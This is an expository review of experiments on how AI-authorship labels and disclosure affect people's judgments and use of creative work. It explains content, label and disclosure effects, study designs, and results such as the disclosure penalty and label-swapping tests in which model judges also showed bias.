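# Does Knowing That an Idea Came from AI Change How People Judge and Use It?

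## What does it mean to separate an AI's idea from the knowledge that an AI produced it?

Suppose a writer who is stuck on a short story asks a chatbot for a plot idea and builds her story on it. The content of the idea may change what she writes, perhaps by giving her a setting she would never have thought of. Knowing that the idea came from a machine may also change what she writes, because she might trust it more than she would trust a friend's idea, or make a point of writing something a machine could not. Both influences reached her at the same time, and nobody could separate them by reading the finished story.

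Since chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, many psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied co-creation, in which people make something with an AI's help. Researchers typically give the help to some people but not others and compare what the two groups make. This shows whether people do better with the tool, but not why. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, point out that such studies usually confound the AI's content with the knowledge that it is AI-generated. Because the two vary together, the comparison cannot show how much each contributes to any difference between the groups.

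### Two co-creation experiments

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. The 95 writers in the comparison group worked alone, and their instructions did not mention AI. Another 100 could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the remaining 98 could request up to five. Nearly nine in ten of the writers who could request ideas did so. They could read the ideas but not paste them into their stories.

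A separate group of 600 people rated the stories on nine-point scales, without knowing that any writer had access to AI. They rated stories from the one-idea group 5.4% more novel than the unaided writers' stories, and stories from the five-idea group 8.1% more novel. Ratings of usefulness, roughly how suitable and publishable a story was, were 3.7% and 9.0% higher, respectively. Writers who had scored low on an earlier test of verbal creativity gained the most. The aided stories also resembled one another more. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, they were 0.87 and 0.72 points closer to their group's average, about a tenth of the full range among the unaided stories.

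The raters had not been told about the AI, so the confound is in what the writers knew. Unlike unaided writers, aided writers had an idea to start from and knew that GPT-4 had written it. No group got a starting idea from a person, or one from GPT-4 without learning its source. The 8.1% gain could come entirely from the plots, or partly from the feeling that a machine had already done the hard first step. The idea may not even have needed to come from an AI, since any three sentences might help someone facing an empty page.

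After collecting the ratings, Doshi and Hauser told the raters which writers had used AI and showed them the AI's ideas. The raters then credited writers who had access to one AI idea with 25.4% less ownership of their stories than unaided writers, and writers who had access to five with 31.0% less. This gap could be a reaction to AI itself or to borrowing, since the aided writers had started from someone else's idea. Raters might have given them just as little credit if the idea had come from a friend.

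*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) examined how AI help affects people's creativity after the help ends. Its first experiment, with 460 people, used the alternate uses task, a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of a common object, such as a tire. For the first three objects, the comparison group worked alone, a second group saw seven uses produced by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a third saw seven GPT-4o strategies for finding uses. The text appeared character by character, as in a chatbot. After playing the video game Snake for a minute, everyone did one more object without help.

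While people had help, the three groups' ideas did not differ detectably in originality. This is surprising because GPT-4o's ideas averaged 3.25 on a five-point originality scale, almost half a point above the ideas people submitted after reading them. In the unaided round, people who had seen strategies produced ideas that were less original and more alike than the comparison group's. Those who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ detectably from the comparison group.

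The second experiment gave 640 people puzzles with one right answer, such as finding the word that goes with *shelf*, *log* and *worm* (*book*). People who saw GPT-4o's answers did better while they had them. People who got hints instead later scored 10.6 percentage points below the comparison group on two puzzles they did without help.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that people in the first experiment may have passed over better ideas because they were skeptical of the AI or preferred to come up with their own. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody saw the same seven uses credited to other people. The lack of change in originality might even reflect two effects that cancelled out, with good suggestions raising originality while distrust of their source kept people from using them.

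Both experiments are dated, and newer models have long overtaken GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The finding about similarity has held up well. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), which reanalyzed pools of ideas from earlier studies, reports less diversity with AI in all 32 of its comparisons. The evidence on what happens after the AI help ends is more mixed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), a set of experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading, those who lost access to an AI did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm, though its follow-up covered only the task people had just finished.

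The basic comparison has hardly changed, however. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) describes the field's usual experiment as one in which people produce work with or without AI assistance. More studies of this kind give a better estimate of the combined effect, but they do not separate the effect of the AI's ideas from the effect of knowing that an AI produced them.

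### Naming the parts

*Content* is the idea, text or image itself, whatever people believe about who made it. *Exposure* means seeing AI-generated content, whether or not one knows AI made it, so a person who scrolls past an unmarked chatbot post has been exposed. A *label* is an accompanying statement of who made the content. In an experiment the label may be false, as when a researcher puts a human name on a chatbot's poem. *Disclosure* is telling people truthfully that content came from AI.

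Suppose researchers have two plot ideas, one from a chatbot and one from a novelist. If they show readers both ideas under the same label, any difference in how readers respond is a *content effect*. If they use one idea and tell half the readers that an AI wrote it and the other half that a novelist did, the difference is a *label effect*. If they use the chatbot's idea and tell only half the readers that a chatbot wrote it, the difference is a *disclosure effect*.

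The label effect and the disclosure effect both measure what happens when an AI label is put on unchanged content, but they differ in what people who don't see the label believe. In a label-effect experiment, those people think a human made the work, while in a disclosure-effect experiment they have to guess, and many will suspect an AI. Before revealing anything, Doshi and Hauser asked their raters how far each story drew on an AI tool, from 0% to 100%. The average answer for stories that people had written alone was 42%, though the question itself may have planted some of that suspicion. An AI label partly confirms what such readers already thought, so one would expect the disclosure effect to be smaller than the label effect for the same story. When either effect is negative, such as lower ratings or less funding, it is called a *disclosure penalty*, and its size is hard to interpret without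 knowing which effect the researchers measured.

People can also respond to an idea in different ways. They can judge it, as Doshi and Hauser's raters did. They can adopt it, which researchers often measure by how closely a person's own idea resembles the one they saw. By that measure, Doshi and Hauser found that the aided stories were about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided stories were to randomly chosen GPT-4 ideas on the same topic. People can also produce something new after seeing an idea, whether or not they adopt any of it. Someone who reads that a tire makes a good swing may find this trite and think of a planter instead. The suggestion influenced her idea even though she didn't adopt it.

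There is no reason to expect that knowing an idea came from an AI will affect people's judgment and use of it in the same way. A person might rate the idea lower because it came from an AI but still use it because they have a deadline in an hour.

### The tools for comparing people

Most experiments relevant to these effects use *random assignment*, in which chance decides which version each participant gets. With enough people, the groups should be similar on average in talent, age and opinion of AI, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the version. Chance still leaves some differences between groups. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, 63% of the writers in the one-idea group had used ChatGPT before, compared with 48% of the unaided writers.

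In a *between-subjects* experiment each participant sees only one condition, and in a *within-subjects* experiment each participant sees all of them. A within-subjects experiment compares each person's own ratings across conditions, so it does not matter that some people rate everything highly. But someone who rates ten poems, half of them with an AI label, can easily work out that the experiment is about labels. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn, 2012) describes studies in economics and psychology in which the two designs gave the same result and others in which they did not.

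*Preregistration* means that researchers publicly post their design and analysis plan before they see any outcomes, and afterwards report every analysis they planned. This keeps them from testing many outcomes and reporting only the one that showed an effect. Doshi and Hauser, for example, committed in advance to dropping any writer assigned to work without AI who admitted to using it, and they dropped three. Novelty and usefulness were the main outcomes in their plan. They present the ownership result as exploratory, so it deserves less weight.

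Researchers compare results across different scales using a standardized effect size, most often Cohen's *d*. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. A *d* of 0.5 means a gap of half a standard deviation, whether the raters used a seven-point or a nine-point scale. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these values arbitrary and advises comparing an effect with others in the same literature. At a *d* of 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the lower-scoring group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

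For comparison, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, estimates that working with an AI increases creativity by 0.27 and reduces the diversity of ideas by 0.86. Both figures are in Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* that corrects for small samples. Effect sizes from within-subjects experiments may not be directly comparable, because researchers may divide by the spread of people's difference scores instead of the spread of the scores themselves. If people's answers in the two conditions are strongly correlated, the spread of the differences is small, and the same gap gives a larger number.

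A finding of "no significant difference" can mean that the effect is absent or that the experiment was too small to detect it. Kumar and colleagues chose the size of their first experiment to have a 70% chance of detecting a moderate effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a better way to report such a result, using an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out every effect larger than some limit.

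### Why the difference matters for labelling rules

Many people want to know when AI helped produce what they read. About 70% of Doshi and Hauser's raters disagreed that it is acceptable to have an AI write an entire story without acknowledging it. California lawmakers have also considered requiring anyone who runs a bot on social media to disclose that they do.

A law requiring publishers to label AI-made stories changes what readers know about a story but not its text. Predicting the law's effect on readers requires measuring the disclosure effect, which is the difference between their responses to the same AI-made story with and without the label. Co-creation studies do not measure this. In Doshi and Hauser's study, the writers knew about the AI but the readers rated the stories without knowing, so the 8.1% gain in novelty might persist or disappear under a labelling law.

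The same goes for the harms. If AI-aided stories resemble one another only because GPT-4 suggests similar plots to everyone, telling writers the source of the plots will not make the stories more varied. That would require changing the suggestions. But if writers rely on the plots partly because they think an AI knows what works, what they are told about the source could matter a good deal.

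## Which experiments can tell the effect of the label from the effect of the content?

Y(s, l) is people's average response to content from source s under label l, where s is H (human) or A (AI) and l is H, A or none. For example, Y(A, H) could be the average rating that readers give AI-written stories under a human byline. The response could also be the money people pledge, or the share of them who pick one text over another.

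When every label is honest, researchers can compare AI work labelled as AI with human work labelled as human, which is Y(A,A) − Y(H,H). Source and label change together in this bundled comparison. Adding and subtracting Y(A,H) leaves the total unchanged but splits it in two:

Y(A,A) − Y(H,H) = [Y(A,H) − Y(H,H)] + [Y(A,A) − Y(A,H)]

The first bracket is the content effect and the second is the label effect. Honest labels never produce Y(A,H), because it requires putting a human's name on an AI's work.

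Here is an invented example, with average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | Human label | AI label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written stories | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.75 |
| AI-written stories | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

The content effect is 5.1 − 4.8 = +0.3 and the label effect is 4.8 − 5.1 = −0.3, so readers like the AI's stories better but mark them down by the same amount when they learn the source. These effects cancel in the bundled comparison, 4.8 − 4.8 = 0, so a researcher who looked only at that comparison might wrongly conclude that readers see no difference between the stories and don't care who wrote them.

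The disclosure effect is only 4.8 − 4.9 = −0.1. This could happen if two thirds of the readers of unlabelled AI stories guessed that an AI wrote them and rated them accordingly. The label would then change what only one third of readers believe about the author, so the disclosure effect would be a third of the label effect.

The AI label also lowers scores less for the human stories (4.7 − 4.8 = −0.1) than for the AI stories. Readers might react this way if the label made them look for faults that only the AI's stories have. Because the two label effects differ, the split between label and content depends on which comparison is used. Going through Y(H,A) instead of Y(A,H) gives a label effect of −0.1 and a content effect of +0.1, which also add up to 0. Statisticians call the −0.2 gap between the two label effects an interaction. When there is an interaction, the label effect depends on whose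 work carries the label, so any estimate has to specify whose work it was.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak's *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) found effects of both content and label, according to the summary in Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht's *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025). AI-written replies generally left people feeling better supported than human-written ones did, but people felt more heard when they believed that a human had replied. When both kinds of reply were accurately labeled, their ratings were equal.

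### Crossing source and label

The most informative experiment tests every combination in the table. Researchers take work by people and work by AI, present each under both labels, and randomly assign participants to the combinations. They can then compute every effect above, including the interaction.

Drug researchers have long used the same idea. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* describes the balanced placebo design, in which half the participants get a drug such as caffeine and half get a placebo. The researchers tell half of each group the truth about what they got and tell the other half the opposite. This separates the effect of the caffeine from the effect of expecting it. It also lets researchers check whether the two effects simply add up, since they may not.

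In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) varied both the image and the label. They showed 30 people AI-generated and real faces, either unlabelled or labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", while recording their brain activity and eye movements. They point out that earlier face studies either varied the image without controlling what viewers believed about its origin, or varied the label on a single set of real photographs. Studies that vary only the label cannot show whether people respond differently to AI-generated and real faces, or what happens when a label is wrong. Brain responses to the two kinds of face did not differ, but faces with a wrong label produced a larger P3 than unlabelled faces. The P3 is a brain signal that researchers associate with reassessing what one is looking at.

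The P3 result probably means that the faces gave viewers some clue to their origin, since nothing else could have alerted them that a label was wrong. In a preliminary study with 169 people, Mitrevska and colleagues had looked for AI-generated faces that people reliably judge to be artificial, and a human label on such a face is harder to believe.

Disbelief can distort any experiment with false labels. *Label Over Logic* (2026) studied how people judge the reasoning in comments whose stated source varied. Several people who saw a human label still suspected an AI because the comments were so polished, and some who saw an AI label inferred a human author from the typos. If readers don't believe a false human byline on an AI's story, Y(A,H) falls towards Y(A,A), and the label effect and the content effect both look too small. Their sum stays correct because Y(A,H) cancels out, so researchers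 can't detect the error from the total.

Crossing label and content also requires researchers to deceive participants in two of the four groups. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* describes the same deception in the balanced placebo design. *Distinguishing caffeine expectancy from pharmacological effects* says that such studies need larger samples and careful checks that participants believed what they were told.

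Detecting an interaction, meaning a difference between the label's effects on AI and human work, takes a large sample. Suppose individual ratings in the invented example have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and a researcher wants the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect. Detecting the label effect of −0.3 on AI stories takes about 680 people. Detecting the −0.2 gap between the two label effects takes about 6,150, nine times as many, because the gap is smaller and is calculated from four noisy averages instead of two. Few experiments on creative work are anywhere near that size, so a crossed study that reports that the label lowered ratings of human and AI work equally may have been too small to detect a difference.

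### The same text under different labels

A simpler design uses one source and varies only the label. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) used two stories of about 200 words, both written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each participant read one story, credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", credited to Claude, or shown with no author line. These conditions give Y(A,H), Y(A,A) and Y(A,none), which are enough to estimate the label effect and the disclosure effect on AI work. Neither effect was reliably different from zero. The experiment cannot measure the content effect because it included no human-written story.

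Other researchers put the labels on human work, which gives Y(H,A) − Y(H,H). In the invented example, this effect is a third as large as the label effect on AI stories. Two studies that each vary only the label can therefore get different results that are both correct, if one uses human work and the other uses AI stories.

The effect of a label also depends on what else people see. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and others in which identical human-written Airbnb profiles carried different labels. The AI label reduced trust only when people thought they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. A person who reads a single story doesn't see such a mix.

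Leaving off a label can remove more than information about the source. When Todasco and Cesare dropped the author line, readers also lost the reminder that the story had an author. The researchers note that a neutral line such as "Author: Anonymous" would have avoided this.

Some people also miss the label. Of the 300 people Todasco and Cesare recruited, 43 could not correctly say afterwards who had supposedly written the story. The researchers excluded them, as planned in advance. But the failure rate was 27% among readers of one story under the human byline and 12% among the other participants, so after the exclusions, the groups were no longer formed by random assignment alone. Keeping everyone in the analysis avoids this problem but dilutes the label effect, because some people never took the label in.

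### Haverals and Martin's style experiment

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) uses thirty passages from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* (1947). The book tells one dull anecdote in ninety-nine ways. A man quarrels with another passenger on a bus, and later a friend tells him to add a button to his overcoat. The thirty passages include a haiku, a Cockney version and one that avoids the letter "e". Haverals and Martin then gave GPT-4 Queneau's plainest version and a one-line instruction for each style, such as to rewrite it as science fiction.

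Haverals and Martin had 556 people each compare five pairs of texts. Each pair had one text by Queneau and one by GPT-4, and people picked the one that better matched the named style. They were randomly assigned to one of three conditions. In the blind condition, the texts were labeled only "A" and "B", and nothing on the screen mentioned AI. In the second condition the labels were correct, and in the third they were reversed, so that GPT-4's text carried Queneau's name. Haverals and Martin also gave the same comparisons to 13 language models. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the AI-written text was chosen. Its last four rows come from follow-up experiments with only models as judges.

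| Judges | Blind | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 |
| 13 models | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 |
| 14 models judging texts by 14 models | 54.5 | 39.9 | 65.7 |
| Models, "award-winning AI" against "a human" | 49.5 | 41.0 | 60.6 |
| Models, "AI-authored" against "Human-authored" | 49.7 | 39.6 | 62.7 |
| Models, same neutral labels, no randomness in the output | 50.5 | 37.4 | 61.2 |

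The human participants' results resemble the invented example. With correct labels, they chose GPT-4's version 47.8% of the time, which is not detectably different from an even split. Without labels, they slightly favored GPT-4's version. A study with only correct labels would have missed that preference.

Haverals and Martin measure bias as the difference between reversed and correct labels, which is 13.7 percentage points for people. This is not the label effect as defined above. Reversing the labels does two things at once: it gives the AI's text a human name and gives the human's text an AI name. In the notation, the AI text's lead goes from Y(A,A) − Y(H,H) to Y(A,H) − Y(H,A), and the change is

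[Y(A,H) − Y(A,A)] + [Y(H,H) − Y(H,A)]

The difference between the results with correct and reversed labels combines how much the AI label lowers the rating of the AI text and how much it lowers the rating of the human text. In the invented example, that is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. People's choices moved 7.5 points from the blind figure when the labels were correct and 6.2 points the other way when they were reversed, a difference of 13.7 points. Percentages of choices don't add up as neatly as ratings do, but the 13.7 points still include both penalties, so a study that relabelled a single text should find a smaller effect.

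The labels differed in more than whether they named a human or an AI. "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" suggests a published writer whose work someone thought worth translating, whereas "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" suggests a product. About 69% of participants had never heard of the book, and excluding those who had did not change the result much, but an author's name and a translator's credit can impress people who don't recognize either.

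Haverals and Martin tried other wordings to deal with this, and the models' bias persisted even when the label called the AI "award-winning". The gap between reversed and correct labels fell from 34.3 points to 19.6 with the award-winning AI and to about 23 with the neutral labels, though they describe the size as comparable. So about a third of the models' original gap seems to have come from the wording. They did not test the other wordings on people, so we don't know how much of people's 13.7-point gap comes from respect for a published author.

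With about thirty people per condition, results for single styles are too noisy to rely on. The lipogram is still worth examining because anyone can check whether it avoids the letter "e". GPT-4's version broke that rule nine times. People chose it 39% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 18% of the time when it was attributed to Queneau. The models' rate rose from 29% to 64% with the same change of label, and some models praised the text for following the rule.

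### What the model judges did

All 13 models responded more strongly to the labels than people did. Haverals and Martin suggest that training on human feedback teaches models to defer to human work, or that models have picked up the criticism that often accompanies the words "AI-generated" in their training text. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not test them.

GPT-4 had written all the AI texts, so the result might have depended on its style. In a further experiment, 14 models each wrote all thirty styles, and each judged every model's texts against Queneau's, making 17,596 judgments. The gap between reversed and correct labels was 25.8 points overall, but it ranged from −6.7 to +70.0 depending on which model judged and which wrote.

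Models are convenient subjects for experiments that swap labels because a model can judge the same pair of texts afresh under new labels, whereas a person will remember the texts. Haverals and Martin examined 5,846 cases in which one model judged the same two texts under correct and reversed labels. The model switched its choice in 32.5% of these cases.

The models also wrote short justifications, which changed along with their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 cited Queneau's invented word "astrohelicoptering" as a sign of real imagination when his text had the human label, and as a distraction when it had the AI label. When a model discussed rule-following under both sets of labels, it used the point in favour of a different text about 30% of the time, compared with 9% for clarity. These justifications may not explain the choices, because the models wrote them after choosing, but they are good evidence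 that a model's written reasons are not a fixed standard that it applies to each text.

The judges were all models available by mid-2025, and newer models may behave differently. When someone uses a model to grade creative work, an accurate author line in the prompt could change the grade.

### Crossing exposure and disclosure

To study how people use an idea as well as how they judge it, researchers can separately vary whether people see AI-generated ideas and whether those ideas carry a truthful label. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues did this with examples that people read before coming up with their own ideas. The outcome is then some property of the new ideas, such as their originality.

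Among people who see no labels, comparing those who read AI-generated examples with those who read human ones gives the content effect, Y(A,none) − Y(H,none). Comparing AI examples with and without the AI label gives the disclosure effect, Y(A,A) − Y(A,none). This design doesn't require deceiving participants, but it can't measure the label effect because nobody sees AI examples labeled as human, Y(A,H).

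*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) includes a study in which people edited a scientific abstract after being told truthfully whether it was the original or an AI's version. By itself, the difference in how much the two groups edited, Y(A,A) − Y(H,H), combines the effects of the label and the content. Separating them also requires people who edit the same abstracts without knowing the source.

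An unlabelled comparison can also include part of the label effect, because clues in the text lead some readers to guess that an AI wrote it. In the invented example, the AI's stories score 0.3 higher than the human stories when both are labelled as human, but only 0.15 higher (4.9 against 4.75) when neither is labelled. The lead halves because two thirds of readers guess that an AI wrote the AI's stories, against half for the human stories, and readers who guess this give lower ratings.

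Researchers can't measure the effect of the label by asking readers to guess the source of unlabelled work and comparing the ratings of those who guessed "AI" with those who guessed "human". *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-generated art, reports that people tend to credit the works they like to humans, whatever their real source. Low ratings may lead people to guess "AI" as easily as the guess leads to low ratings. To learn which way the influence runs, as *Beauty Is Human* points out, researchers have to manipulate either how much people like a work or what they believe about its source.

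### Rating first, then learning the source

Researchers can also ask people to rate something without a label, then tell them its source and ask them to rate it again. This within-subjects comparison makes small changes easier to see.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) is a study of this kind with 261 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. The researchers had GPT-4o suggest scenarios for six purposes of writing (persuading, interacting, reflecting, describing, exploring and imagining) and picked three for each. The scenarios included an apology, an encouraging letter to a friend in hospital, an encyclopedia entry about an animal and a passage from a novel. GPT-4o wrote the 18 texts, and the researchers translated and corrected them.

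Each person read four texts. After each one, they rated its fictitious author for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and said how much they would like to deal with the author again. The researchers then told them that a certain percentage of the text was "generated or edited by AI", highlighted the sentences in question, and repeated the questions. They picked the percentage at random from 0 to 100, in steps of ten.

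All five ratings fell further as the percentage of AI involvement rose. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring and likability fell more for personal letters than for descriptive texts, while ratings of competence fell less. Readers' comments fit this pattern. One doubted the sincerity of an apology with only 10% AI involvement, and another 103 complained about a lack of effort, 77 of them after a percentage of 50 or more.

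People who scored higher on a questionnaire about AI literacy lowered their ratings less steeply as the percentage rose. Those who said they used AI well were more forgiving about the author's competence, those who said they could spot AI were more forgiving about likability, and those who said they could resist an AI's influence were more forgiving about caring and future contact. Nakano and colleagues report that literacy mattered less than the kind of writing. Participants rated their own skills, and nobody assigned literacy at random, so enthusiasm for AI rather than knowledge of it might soften the reaction. Teaching people about AI would not necessarily have the same effect.

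The study measured changes in people's opinion of the author, not of the text. For people told "100%", the change is the disclosure effect, Y(A,A) − Y(A,none). For people told "0%", the change is Y(A,H) − Y(A,none), because the researchers had in effect put a false human label on an AI's text. Some of these people thought better of the author as a result. Because the researchers assigned the percentages at random, the difference between the 0% and 100% groups is a label effect. Measuring it required deceiving participants, as did the experiments with swapped labels.

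Asking the same person twice can bias the measured drop in ratings in either direction. Someone who has just called an author trustworthy may not want to take it back a minute later, which makes the drop too small. But people who learn that an AI wrote the text and immediately get the same questions again can guess that the researchers expect a change, and this inflates the drop. Nobody knows which effect is stronger here. The 0% group helps somewhat because its members also answered twice, but being told "100%" is a much stronger hint that the researchers expect a change than being told "0%".

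Researchers usually control for order effects by having half the participants do things in the opposite order, but that is impossible here because people cannot forget what they have learned. Readers were blind only for the first text. By the second, they knew that news about AI was coming, so the ratings they gave before hearing it may already have allowed for it. Splitting people into separate groups avoids these problems but requires far more participants.

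### Before and after a disclosure rule

Sometimes a company or a government runs this experiment by accident, as when the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI. Researchers can compare how AI projects did before the rule, when they had no label, with how they did after it. If nothing else changed, the difference is the effect of disclosure.

Other things usually do change, such as the economy and public opinion of AI. A common remedy, called difference-in-differences, is to subtract the change among projects that didn't use AI, which should have been affected by the same outside changes. This assumes that the rule itself doesn't affect those projects. But once AI projects must disclose their use of AI, the absence of a notice suggests that a human did the work. In the invented example, AI work would go from 4.9 to 4.8 under the rule, and human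 work, which readers now take to be human, from 4.75 to 4.8. The method would give an effect of −0.15, although disclosure lowered the figure for AI work by only 0.1. Mitrevska and colleagues mention a similar spillover from warnings on disputed news, where items without a warning gained credibility.

Creators also react to the rule. Some will stop using AI, and some will use it without saying so. If creators with the weakest projects are the most likely to do either, the projects that carry the label will be better on average than earlier AI projects, and may raise as much money even though backers dislike the label. Researchers can reduce this problem by following projects already under way when the rule takes effect, if there are any, or by comparing each creator's projects from before and after the rule.

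These studies still have an advantage over laboratory experiments because the people in them spend their own money on things they want and don't know that anyone is studying them.

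## Do people rate the same creative work lower when told that AI made it?

Readers rate stories and poems modestly lower when told that AI wrote them. The largest body of evidence comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026), which reports 16 preregistered experiments conducted with 27,491 people in the United States between March 2023 and June 2024.

In all 16 experiments, participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, read and rate one short piece of writing. The researchers randomly assign each participant to be told that a person or an AI wrote it, and the text is the same either way. ChatGPT wrote the texts in 15 of the experiments, so the human label in those is false.

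Raj and colleagues call the result a disclosure penalty and describe the readers who saw the human label as "blind". But those readers believed that a person had written the text, so the experiments measure a label effect, Y(A,A) − Y(A,H), which is the difference in ratings between AI text labeled as AI and the same text labeled as human. The disclosure effect, which compares the AI label with no label, would probably be smaller for the same texts.

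The human label credited the text to "a poet" in the first experiment and to "a participant in a prior study" in the rest, so respect for a published author can't explain the penalty here. It might explain part of the gap that Haverals and Martin measured, since their readers saw Queneau's name.

According to *The authenticity penalty*, a summary written for publishers, the AI label lowered readers' ratings by 6.2% on average (*d* = 0.24), or about a third of a point on the scales they used. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments.

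### Does the kind of writing matter?

Raj and colleagues suspected that readers would mind an AI author more when the writing seemed more distinctively human. They tested versions of this idea in five experiments with 13,099 people, who rated creativity, quality and enjoyment from 1 to 7.

In Study 1a, 1,342 people each read one of six ChatGPT poems. The poems were about impermanence, regret or memory, with a first-person and a third-person version of each. The AI label lowered the average creativity rating from 4.86 to 4.42 for first-person poems and from 4.57 to 4.44 for third-person poems.

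Whether this experiment shows an overall penalty seems to depend on the statistical method. An analysis of variance, which averages the label's effect over all six poems, showed a significant drop on all three ratings, while a regression with the same variables showed no significant drop on any of them. The regression included every interaction between label, topic and perspective, so its estimate for the label applies only to one reference poem, the third-person poem about impermanence, which about a sixth of the participants read. When Raj and colleagues removed the interactions, the regression also showed the penalty.

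Study 1b has the same problem. Its 2,755 participants read prose or a poem with a neutral, positive or negative tone. The planned regression found a significant drop only for enjoyment, but it estimated the label's effect for neutral prose alone, where creativity ratings were almost identical (4.76 with the human label, 4.75 with the AI label). Averaged over all six texts, ratings were lower with the AI label by 0.22 points for creativity, 0.20 for quality and 0.29 for enjoyment. The evidence that tone or format changes the penalty was weak and inconsistent.

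In Study 1c, Raj and colleagues tested narrative perspective again, with 2,753 people and stories by GPT-4, a newer model. They predicted that telling readers AI wrote a story would lower ratings more for first-person stories than for third-person ones. Disclosure lowered creativity and quality ratings by about 0.2 points for both. Enjoyment ratings fell by 0.43 points for first-person stories and 0.24 for third-person ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In Study 1a, enjoyment had also dropped more for first-person writing, so perspective may matter a little for enjoyment.

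The clearest exception was Study 1d, in which 2,739 people read stories about humans, animals or aliens. With human characters, the AI label lowered enjoyment from 5.11 to 4.73. With alien characters, it made no difference (4.55 and 4.56). The label also lowered creativity ratings less for the alien stories, though the penalty for quality was no smaller. This may be because human authors don't know what it is like to be an alien either.

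The pattern did not hold up in Study 1e (3,510 people), for which Raj and colleagues rewrote the stories and added robots. This time the AI label lowered creativity ratings for alien stories from 5.15 to 4.69, twice the drop for stories about humans (5.17 to 4.94). Animal characters, which had not reliably changed the penalty in Study 1d, now increased it for creativity and quality. Each experiment tested several kinds of character on three ratings, so some comparisons will look significant by chance. The earlier alien result was probably one of them, or else it depended on those particular stories.

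### What failed to shrink the penalty

After these five experiments, Raj and colleagues varied the circumstances in which people judge the writing rather than the writing itself. They also began measuring only how appealing people found the writing, using a multi-question scale. The table gives average appeal under each label in the main tests. In the rows about a humanized author, the human author was humanized in the same way as the AI.

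| Study | Condition | Human label | AI label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (3,590 people) | Judge the text's objective quality | 5.79 | 5.34 | −0.45 |
| 2 | Judge the text as art | 5.68 | 5.28 | −0.40 |
| 3a (1,526 people) | No article beforehand | 5.58 | 5.37 | −0.21 |
| 3a | Article on quantum computing first | 5.62 | 5.29 | −0.33 |
| 3a | Article on AI's emotional abilities first | 5.51 | 5.08 | −0.43 |
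| 3a | Article on AI's cognitive abilities first | 5.56 | 5.08 | −0.48 |
| 3c (864 people) | Author only identified | 5.57 | 5.42 | −0.15 |
| 3c | Author humanized | 5.91 | 5.25 | −0.66 |
| 3d (909 people) | Author only identified | 5.87 | 5.53 | −0.34 |
| 3d | Author humanized | 5.90 | 5.47 | −0.43 |
| 3e (908 people) | Author only identified | 5.66 | 5.38 | −0.28 |
| 3e | Author humanized | 5.68 | 5.40 | −0.28 |

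In Study 2, Raj and colleagues found about the same penalty for AI among readers who judged the writing's artistry as among those who judged its quality and coherence. They had expected a larger penalty in the artistry group because earlier work had suggested that people distrust algorithms more for pleasure than for practical purposes.

Study 3a tested whether people mark AI writing down because they underestimate what AI can do. Reading about impressive AI did not reduce the penalty. The penalty was larger after the articles about AI than after the one about quantum computing, though the differences could be due to chance. In Study 3b, with 1,799 people, factual details about the AI author made no reliable difference either.

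Only humanizing the AI had a large effect in this group of experiments. When Raj and colleagues gave the AI author a name, a gender and a picture in Study 3c, the penalty grew from 0.15 to 0.66 points. They had predicted this, reasoning that people resent a machine that poses as a person. But the effect disappeared in two follow-up experiments, the second of which made the AI sound even more human, so the first result was an outlier.

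These comparisons test interactions, so they need very large samples. Even Study 2, the largest of the 16 experiments, gives a fairly imprecise estimate. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from an artistic penalty 0.12 points larger than the practical one to an artistic penalty 0.22 points smaller, a difference of about half the practical penalty. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence against the penalty disappearing than against it shrinking.

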